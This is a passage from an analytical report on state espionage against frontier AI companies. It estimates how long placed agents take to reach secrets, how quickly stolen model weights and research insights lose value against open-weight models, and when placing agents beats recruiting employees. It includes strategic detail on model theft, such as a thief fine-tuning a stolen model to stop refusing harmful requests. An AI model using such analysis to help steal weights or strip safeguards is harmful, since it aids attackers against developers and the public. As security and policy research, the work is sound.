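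OpenAI also warns its staff about spies, according to the Journal's report. In one training scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about their work and turns out to be a spy. Company leaders have warned employees that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Employees of Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

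Nearly all this advice is about outsiders who approach honest employees. It should make it harder to recruit people who already work at the company, but it does little about a colleague who was working for a state before joining. Keeping whiteboards clean helps a bit against both.

### What stricter security would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to notice the constraints at level 3, and think levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how a company operates. At level 4, employees would face strict rules on foreign travel, have their publications reviewed and be screened when they left secure rooms. Level 5 would confine all work on the most protected insights to approved sites, possibly with living quarters attached, and its rules would allow no exceptions even if critical systems failed.

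The ban on working across top compartments could do the most damage to research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. OpenAI seems to have had a mild version of this problem, since City AM reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

The experts in the RAND study mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against leading states and expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense to a particular company. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Aschenbrenner accepted that a 10 percent slowdown could hurt a company whose competitors didn't share it, but argued that the United States would still gain if every lab accepted one. His argument makes a requirement for every lab more plausible than one company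 voluntarily moving to security level 5.

Even a company that wanted secure buildings and cleared staff could not have them quickly. The buildings alone can take years to construct and accredit, and a supply of cleared staff also takes a long time to build up.

### Two timelines

The dated evidence covers only parts of an agent's path into a company, so the two timelines below rely on assumptions. Both follow an agent who gets a research job on the first application, at a frontier company with security around levels 2 and 3.

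| Stage | Already has a doctorate | Must first earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the state and preparation | 6 months (assumed) | 6 months (assumed) |
| Doctorate | None | 60 months (assumed) |
| Work experience before a frontier company will hire | None | 24 months (assumed) |
| Application to first day | 4 months (assumed) | 4 months (assumed) |
| First day to first useful research insight | 1 month (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) |
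| Total to first insight | 11 months | 95 months |
| Further wait for a restricted project | 12 months (assumed) | 12 months (assumed) |
| Total to restricted project | 23 months | 107 months |
| Further wait for read access to weights | 12 months (assumed) | 12 months (assumed) |
| Total to weights | 35 months | 119 months |

If a state decided in November 2026 to use a researcher who already had a doctorate, that person would see a first insight in October 2027. A student chosen on the same day would see one in October 2034. The researcher would take 11 months, which is close to Montes's nine, and for much the same reason. The student would take almost eight years, well above the minimum median of five years and eight months for the five historical cases.

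Reports about OpenAI's code and chat give some support to the one-month wait for a first insight. The wait for weights is the weakest assumption, because most researchers would never get permission to read them. The assumption of two years' work experience is also doubtful. If a company hired the student straight from university, the first insight would come sooner, at 71 months, but that is still almost six years after the state's decision.

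If tighter vetting added a year-long clearance process, the researcher's time to a first insight would more than double, from 11 months to 23, while the student's would grow by only 13 percent, from 95 months to 107. Two rejected applications would have the same effect if each added six months.

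## How fast stolen model weights lose their value

An agent gets read access to the weights late in a placement, and the model they copy will soon have newer competitors. How much that matters depends on why the state wants the model. It may want to be ahead of its rivals, or to have a model that others can't download. It may also want a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems, that does harm regardless of what other models exist.

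Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND had studied model theft, said in a 2024 interview that whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights depends on what the attacker wants (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He accepted that newer models matter for competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage". He was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible, which the release of a better model a few months later would not prevent.

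### Being ahead of rivals

A thief can't overtake the developer just by stealing its model, because the developer still has the model and is probably working on a better one. At best, the thief catches up with the developer and gets ahead of everyone else.

Stealing the leading model puts a thief level with the leader only briefly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (tests of what models can do) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each model that set a record on release, the researchers counted the days until another model beat it.

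GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. GPT-5 led for 61 days.

These short leads make stolen weights seem to lose value more suddenly than they do, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, a difference that a thief using GPT-5 would hardly have noticed.

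The rise in the best score is a better guide to how much a thief loses. Epoch AI finds a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the rise at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. At 14 points a year, a stolen model is only about two points behind after seven weeks, but after a year it is 14 points behind, more than half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

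To keep up with the leader, a state would have to steal a new model about seven times a year, and each theft would give the company another chance to catch the agent. The state would also need agents at more than one company. In Epoch AI's later scores, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic made three and Google made two, so an agent who could copy every OpenAI model would still have missed five.

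Nevo's "years of advantage" looks too long for a country with strong AI companies of its own. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. A country without such companies may be many years from building a frontier model, but it can download an open-weight one. For example, nine days before the interview appeared, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which scores slightly higher than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

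### Having what others can't download

Once an equally good open-weight model exists, stolen weights no longer give a thief exclusive capabilities. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

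For each day, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and the four-month figure is the average over all the days.

The test for "significantly better" favors open-weight models. The researchers recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of them.

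For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.0. The first leading model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on 18 November 2025 with 153.1, so the lag that day was five months on scores alone. If the resampling test treated those two models as tied, the lag would run from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead with 155.1, and would be a little over four months. Over the whole period, requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

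A thief might have had an exclusive model for even longer than six months. Epoch AI measures the lag from the day the older model lost the lead, which leaves out the time it spent in the lead. Someone who stole the model on release day would have had it for that time too. The table uses the index scores to give the lag from release for five former leaders.

| Leading model | Released | Score | Open-weight model that passed it | Released | Months exclusive |
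|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 144.8 | July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 144.8 | July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | July 2026 | 8 |

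For the ten models that took the lead between September 2024 and February 2026, the median time until an open-weight model passed them is about seven months. No open-weight model had passed the next three leaders by the start of August 2026, but including them as unfinished cases barely changes the median. Some individual times depend on small score differences. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 points, so the four months in that row could easily have been longer.

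Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why their estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

### Why the lag depends on the task

An average over dozens of benchmarks hides differences between tasks, which matter to a state that wants a model for one purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

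The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks on their own. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and its networks lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

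A newer estimate is close to the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the index, was six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so this does not show that the gap has grown since July. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, so the lag exceeds four months in at least one field besides cyber.

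The gap is harder to express in months for the most difficult cyber tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and failed at the hardest levels of a test based on real flaws in the Chrome browser. Yet Kimi K3 scores higher on the general index than any model released before March 2026. A state that stole a model for difficult hacking might therefore keep its advantage well after an open-weight model had passed the stolen one on that index.

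### A theft on release day

Suppose someone had stolen GPT-5's weights on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it, and started using them one, four or twelve months later. The table compares GPT-5's Epoch AI score of 150.0 with the scores of the best alternatives on each start date.

| First use | Best model available | GPT-5 against the best | Best open-weight model | GPT-5 against open-weight |
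|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, after 1 month | GPT-5, 150.0 | Level | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 144.8 | 5.2 points ahead |
| December 2025, after 4 months | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 3.1 points behind | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 3.5 points ahead |
| August 2026, after 12 months | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 12.5 points behind | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 7.3 points behind |

After one month, the thief would have had the best model in the world, though OpenAI would have had it too. After four months, the stolen model would no longer have been the best, but it still wasn't available for anyone to download. After a year, Kimi K3 was much better and free, so the stolen model would not have been worth keeping for general use.

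In this case, a theft could therefore still have been worthwhile even if followed by a delay of a few months. It is uncertain how long a real thief would need. They would need chips, the architecture and people who understand machine learning, but Nevo considered all this minor compared with producing the weights.

### Doing harm with an old model

GPT-5's capabilities would not have changed between August 2025 and August 2026, so it could still help with the same attacks, provided that the targets were still vulnerable. This supports Nevo's answer about misuse.

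Targets can become less vulnerable, however. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. If defenders use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in their software, an old stolen model will have fewer flaws to exploit. But repairs take time to reach users, and publishing them can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

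Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a state that wants this ability doesn't need to steal it. The ability is still dangerous, but a stolen model that offers nothing more does not add to the danger. A stolen harmful ability therefore also loses its value once an open-weight model matches it.

The theft could still matter if the thief did serious damage before open-weight models caught up, since their later release would not undo it. It could also matter if the stolen model had a harmful ability that open-weight models took years to match, or that their developers decided not to release. The stolen model could then stay useful for far longer than seven months.

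### Restricted and unreleased models

The times measured so far are for widely released models, but the most valuable weights may belong to a model that its developer restricts or has not yet released. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organisations, is the best-measured example. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

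By a rough estimate, open-weight models will need a little over a year to match Mythos Preview on cyber tasks if they stay six to seven months behind that trend. AISI found some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. It says its lag estimates do not predict whether future open-weight models will make similar jumps.

A developer can offer both public and restricted access to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products it released on 9 November use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Because anyone can buy access to such a model's general abilities from the first day, a thief gains mainly the abilities that the safeguards would block.

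If an agent copies a model three months before its release, the thief has three extra months with a model that no customer can use. That advantage would last longer if the company decided the model was too dangerous to release, unless a competitor released something similar.

### Safeguards and chips

Nevo pointed out that a company can't monitor a stolen model that the thief is running, and that the thief can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. This makes a stolen copy more useful for an attack than a paid subscription to the same model, which the company could monitor and cut off.

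Open-weight models offer the same freedom from safeguards, though. AISI says that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 assisted with offensive cyber operations. The lack of safeguards therefore makes stolen weights more valuable while they are exclusive, but does not prolong that exclusivity.

Stolen weights are worth less because running them takes chips, and how much less depends on how widely the state wants to use them. In 2024 Nevo called the computing needed to run a stolen model negligible, which still seems right for a single attack. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at the developer's advertised prices.

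Using a model across a whole economy, however, takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of output for Fable 5.2. At that price, which presumably includes a profit, a trillion tokens of output would cost $40 million. A state would also need enough advanced chips to produce them, which it may not be able to get even if it has the money.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run than the closed models they match. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Claude Opus 4.5 and performed similarly on the short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices are an imperfect guide to how many chips a model needs, but this difference is so large that a state short of chips might abandon stolen weights as soon as an open-weight model matched their performance.

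## How fast research insights lose their value

A research insight has no benchmark score, so nobody can look up when a free alternative surpassed it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time during which an insight gives an advantage its "shelf life", which they think can last anywhere from weeks to years. It can end when someone finds a better method or when someone else finds the same method independently.

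An insight can become public years before it goes out of date, or go out of date while it is still secret. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and language models still use it nine years later, but it lost all its value as a secret on the day of publication. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 on dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the advice gave too little to data. Even if a company had kept the 2020 rule secret and nobody else had worked it out, the rule would have been out of date in two years.

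An insight stops being useful when a better method replaces it or others rediscover it, whichever comes first. Estimates of how quickly AI methods improve give a rough idea of how soon replacement happens. The best evidence on how soon rediscovery happens is the few dated cases in which one company matched another.

### How quickly methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach the same performance. If training a model to the same performance on the same chips took 90 days last year and 30 days this year, progress was threefold. Most estimates count better data as well as better algorithms.

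Early estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell roughly threefold a year. That estimate stops before the first reasoning models and leaves out improvements made after the main training run. It is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold according to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*.

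Newer estimates disagree with one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put progress at about sixfold a year. They gave each model a single capability score, C, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much extra computing power helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Models in one family share a training recipe, so b is the same for all of them and a comparison between them gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

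The weak point of this estimate is that only twelve models determine k. Using the first Llama family alone gives fivefold progress, Llama 2 fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no progress to fiftyfold. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. For each of a series of benchmark scores, the author found the least computing power that any model had needed to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was about sixtyfold a year, and the median was sixteenfold. The author expects about twentyfold, with an 80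 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computing power, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the reader withdrew the objection. The estimation method is still noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band as Grok 3 about a week later with much less computing power, and the author admits that this does not reflect a tenfold improvement in methods in that week.

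MIRI's figure is also high because it measures how cheaply followers can repeat what a leader has already done. Without stealing any secrets, followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. If catching up is this fast, a state can get much of what it wants by waiting, which makes insights less worth stealing.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models instead of training them. They used prices for open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, because competition should keep those prices close to cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines this estimate with three for training to get about 2.5-fold a year, with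 a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The running-cost estimate counts most in that figure, so the figure does not rule out faster progress in training. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of about tenfold a year for training once later stages are included, but describes anything from twofold to fiftyfold as unsurprising.

### What it costs to use old methods

Suppose a state obtains all of a frontier company's methods and uses them six months later without improving them. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they become about 1.7 times as efficient in six months (the square root of three), so the state needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as the company to get the same result. If they become six times as efficient each year, it needs about 2.4 times as much. The table shows the same calculation for each of the recent estimates.

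| Estimate | What it covers | Progress in a year | Extra computing power after 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5-fold | 1.6 times | 6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Running models | 3-fold | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training | 6-fold | 2.4 times | 36 times |
| Epoch AI author's guess | Training, including later stages | 10-fold | 3.2 times | 100 times |
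| MIRI author's expectation | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 4.5 times | 400 times |

An agent's information starts to age on the day the agent learns it. A student who takes almost eight years to get into a company will see the methods in use there when they arrive, so the wait does not make their first report less current.

Old stolen methods can still save money for a state whose own methods are even older. Suppose the leader's training run costs $100 million and cost rises in line with computing power. At threefold annual progress, a state using year-old methods would pay $300 million to match that run, while stolen methods six months old would cut the cost to about $170 million. At sixfold progress, the costs would be $600 million and $240 million. A state whose own researchers are only six months behind would save nothing.

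These rates may change before an agent placed today reaches any secrets. Tadepalli ran simulations to test whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or human researchers. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of the runs, though Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. Faster progress would make stolen methods outdated sooner than the table suggests.

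### How soon others find the same method

Reasoning models are the clearest dated case. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1, in a paper dated 22 January 2025. That was a little over four months after the early version of o1 and less than two months after the full release.

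Someone who stole OpenAI's method on the day of the September release would therefore have had about four months before anyone could read a working alternative for free. An insider could have had longer, because OpenAI must have been using the method before it had a product to release. If an agent had learned it six months before the release (an invented figure), the secret would have stayed useful for more than ten months. But DeepSeek must also have had its method before publishing it, so a state that already knew of DeepSeek's unpublished work would have gained less from OpenAI's method.

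The dates can't show how DeepSeek found the method. Its researchers may have been working on the idea before o1 appeared, or the release may have convinced them that it was worth trying. They may also have learned from o1's answers. According to Epoch AI's article, the short interval is easier to explain if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation, but the article also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not account for all of the catching up by Chinese models. A leak, or a conversation with someone who knew the method, could have produced the same interval, so a quick match is not evidence of theft.

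Four months may not be typical. A rediscovery can be dated only if someone announces it, so the record omits companies that find a competitor's trick and say nothing, as well as insights that nobody has found again. Reasoning models were also unusually easy for competitors to notice, and a hidden training trick could stay secret much longer.

Benchmark scores suggest that the leading companies are about equally far apart. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another on their scale. The best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so 0.2 points represents a little over four months. But two companies can reach the same score by different methods. Even if a second US company has found the same insight, a state can't get it freely unless one of the companies publishes it or an employee takes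 it elsewhere.

### Why an insight can outlast a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model, because an insight can improve every model its holder trains afterwards. For example, a stolen technique that cuts the computing power needed for a training run by a quarter would do so for each new model until something better replaced it.

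Those savings are due to the theft only until the state's own researchers would have found the technique anyway. If that would have taken four months and the state starts a large training run every six months, it might not start any run in time to benefit. An insight that would otherwise have taken three years to find would improve about six runs.

Insights also combine, but their joint gain is smaller than their separate gains would imply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested several improvements on small language models, one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold increase in efficiency over an older design, but the measured increase was 7.9-fold. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, so a state that already has good methods would gain less from a stolen one than tests of that method alone suggest.

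Their study also found that insights vary widely in value. Most of the individual changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain. In their reconstruction of progress to 2023, two innovations, the transformer and the 2022 correction to training budgets, account for 88 percent of the gains on a logarithmic scale. If the value of today's secrets is similarly uneven, an agent could report dozens of genuine techniques that make little difference and one that is worth more than all the others combined.

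The evidence for this is weaker than the 88 percent figure suggests. The largest model in the experiments had only about 29 million learned numbers, tiny by current standards, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of 2023 models. According to the Epoch AI article, the researchers did not measure gains from better data in their own experiments or cover improvements made after the main training run. Its author thinks better data accounts for most of the progress. But the article supports the idea that basic designs last, because DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and the two are not very different as algorithms.

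### What the holder needs

The same insight can be worth much more to a state with many chips than to one with few. In experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's article reports an advantage of 6.3-fold for one small run and 26-fold for a run thirty times as large. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* estimates that the transformer's gain is 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale, but finds no training gain from multi-query attention, another design change.

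A state also needs chips to find out whether a technique works. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones. A state that can't run large tests has to rely on the agent's account of which ideas work. Even then, a technique that suits one company's chips and data may work less well with another's.

DeepSeek is often cited as an example of good methods making up for a small budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that its models competed with leading US models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and money. The company reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A state without a company like this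 would have trouble doing much with DeepSeek's methods, and even more trouble with a competitor's.

Better methods also don't make up for a lack of chips for long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a state that started level with the leader and had its latest methods, but added no chips, would have a fifth of the leader's training computing power after a year. Growth may have slowed since that estimate, because according to the Epoch AI article, models improved over the previous year without much increase in training computing power.

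Techniques applied after the main training run are an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these are relatively cheap to use, and that a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's article cites a 2023 estimate that one such technique is usually worth as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training computing power. A state with few chips might therefore gain more from one stolen technique and a downloadable model than from a full recipe for training a model from scratch.

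Data can be as hard to obtain as chips. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice tasks for their models, according to the same article. An agent might learn how a company filters its training data or designs those tasks, but the state would still have to collect the data or build the tasks itself.

The last requirement is skilled engineers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that training a large model is a sophisticated engineering problem, so even plenty of computing power does not guarantee a powerful model. Skilled engineers can also fill gaps in an incomplete report, while less experienced ones might follow it exactly and not know why the training run failed.

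Some gaps are unavoidable, because part of what makes a method work may exist only in the minds of the people who use it. An agent who copies documents will miss it. One who spends a year on the team may learn it by doing the work, but will find it harder to report than code. Researchers who change employers can use this unwritten knowledge every day in their new jobs. A placed agent could do the same by leaving to work for the state directly, but would then stop learning the company's new methods.

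## Whether a slow placement can still pay

A slow placement may still be useful, even though many of a frontier company's present secrets will lose their value long before the agent can reach them. A student whom a state picks today would need almost eight years to see the company's research.

A student who gets into a company in 2034 will be in a position to take the secrets it has then. A slow placement is therefore unsuitable only for a state that wants one particular secret that exists now, such as the weights of a certain model.

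### Ageing starts with the theft

Suppose a secret stays useful for L months from the day the agent takes it, and the state starts using it d months later. If the secret is worth the same in every month of its useful life, the share of its value that remains is

(L − d) / L

or nothing if d is longer than L. Time to access does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the agent waited one year or ten. The table gives the share left for three useful lives. Four months is roughly the interval between OpenAI's early o1 and DeepSeek's published alternative, and seven months is the median time before an open-weight model passed a former leader. Two years stands for a more durable insight.

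| Useful life | Use after 1 month | Use after 3 months | Use after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 75% | 25% | Nothing |
| 7 months | 86% | 57% | 14% |
| 24 months | 96% | 88% | 75% |

The delay d includes the time the agent needs to understand and report the material, and the time the state's engineers need to apply it. Cutting d from three months to one would triple the value of a four-month secret, but that value would be the same whether the agent took seven years or one to gain access.

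Real secrets lose their value gradually, except when somebody publishes them and it disappears overnight. Including a gradual decline would change the percentages, but the calculation would still leave out time to access.

### What does penalise waiting

Waiting costs a state something for other reasons. The race may be over before the agent arrives, the agent may never arrive, or the company may no longer be worth spying on. A simple formula covers the first two of these risks:

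value = p × v × min(S, D − T)

Here p is the chance that the agent reaches the secrets, and v is the value of one year's access. T is the time until the agent gains access, S is how long the agent then stays, and D is the deadline after which further secrets would no longer change who leads in AI. All three are in years, with T and D counted from the state's decision. The agent has useful access for S years or until the deadline, whichever comes first. If the agent gains access after the deadline, the value is zero.

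The value of a year's access should exclude anything the state could get without an agent. Chinese companies, for example, already learn a good deal from the answers of American models. According to Just Security, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

This example compares two options using invented numbers. A placement has a 10 percent chance of success, takes seven years and gives five years of access. Recruiting an existing employee has the same chance of success, but takes one year and gives two years of access. With v set at 1, the results are in expected years of access.

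| Deadline | One recruitment attempt | One placement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0 |
| 9 years | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 12 years or more | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The placement is better only if the deadline is more than nine years away. This advantage depends entirely on the assumption that a placed agent stays longer than a recruited employee. If both stayed for two years, the placement would never be worth more than the recruitment attempt, however distant the deadline.

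The formula suits research insights better than weights, because an agent can collect insights throughout the stay. If a state wants to copy one model once, it gains nothing from keeping an agent in the company for three extra years. A long stay would help with weights only if the agent could copy several models in turn, and each copy would bring a new risk of getting caught.

### Changing the numbers

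The next table shows how far away the deadline must be for a placement to beat the recruitment attempt. As before, the attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the placed agent stays for five years.

| Time to access | 5% chance of success | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | 7 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 7 years | 11 years | 9 years | 8 years |
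| 14 years | 18 years | 16 years | 15 years |

The one-year row is close to the 11 months estimated earlier for a researcher who already has a doctorate. Placing such a person makes sense even with a fairly early deadline, so the doubts about slow placements apply mainly to students and to careers like Guillaume's. If the placement's chance of success is below 4 percent, it is worth less than the recruitment attempt in every row, even with five full years of access.

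A longer wait also lowers the chance of success. Suppose one in ten of the remaining attempts fails in each year before access, because someone exposes the agent or the agent loses interest. After seven years, 48 percent of the placements would be left, while 90 percent of the recruitment attempts would survive their single year. If both started with a 10 percent chance of success, the placement would need a deadline almost 11 years away once these losses are counted.

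A year of access in the 2030s may be worth more or less than a year now. If the value of a year's access grew by 20 percent annually because AI was becoming more important, a deadline just under eight years away would be enough. If the value instead fell by 10 percent annually because the state wanted results soon, the deadline would have to be more than 11 years away.

The case for a placement is weaker once its cost and the option of repeated recruitment attempts are considered. With a distant deadline, a placement is worth 0.50, two and a half times as much as one recruitment attempt, so it is a good use of money only if it costs less than two and a half attempts. A state could instead make one recruitment attempt a year during the time its student would have spent studying. Seven such attempts, if independent, would have a 52 percent chance of at least one success.

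The attempts might well not be independent, because an employee who refuses may tell the company, which will then be more careful. If each attempt lowered the next one's chance by a fifth, three attempts would be worth 0.49, slightly less than the placement. The comparison therefore depends on how much a failed approach alerts the target, and nobody outside the intelligence services has good figures for that.

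The state can also place several agents. If ten students each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 percent, again assuming their chances were independent. At about $120,000 each, roughly what Cherkasov's university courses cost, their studies would cost $1.2 million. That is cheap for a major government, but all ten would still arrive after seven years, so placing more agents would not help the state meet an early deadline.

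### What steady spying did for East Germany

The formula assumes that every additional year of access is worth having. The best evidence for this comes from the Stasi, which spied on West German industry for decades. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the flow of information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with the gap between West and East German total factor productivity in each industrial sector. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

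The Stasi may have spied hardest in sectors that were about to improve or fall behind anyway, so simply comparing sectors could mislead. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) explains that Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at what happened when informants suddenly left because they retired or lost their jobs. These exits cut the flow of information for reasons that had little to do with East German factories, so if productivity in the sector then suffered, the lost information is a likely cause.

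Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. The estimate varies between versions of their research. In a working paper, they use a different measure and estimate that the productivity gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider. ITIF (2020), a US think tank on technology policy, cites a 2017 version in which East German productivity would have been 10.3 percent lower.

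The same version put the return at more than 500 to one, on a programme that cost €11 million. Intelligence costs are hard to count, but if the true cost was ten times higher, the return would still have been above 50 to one.

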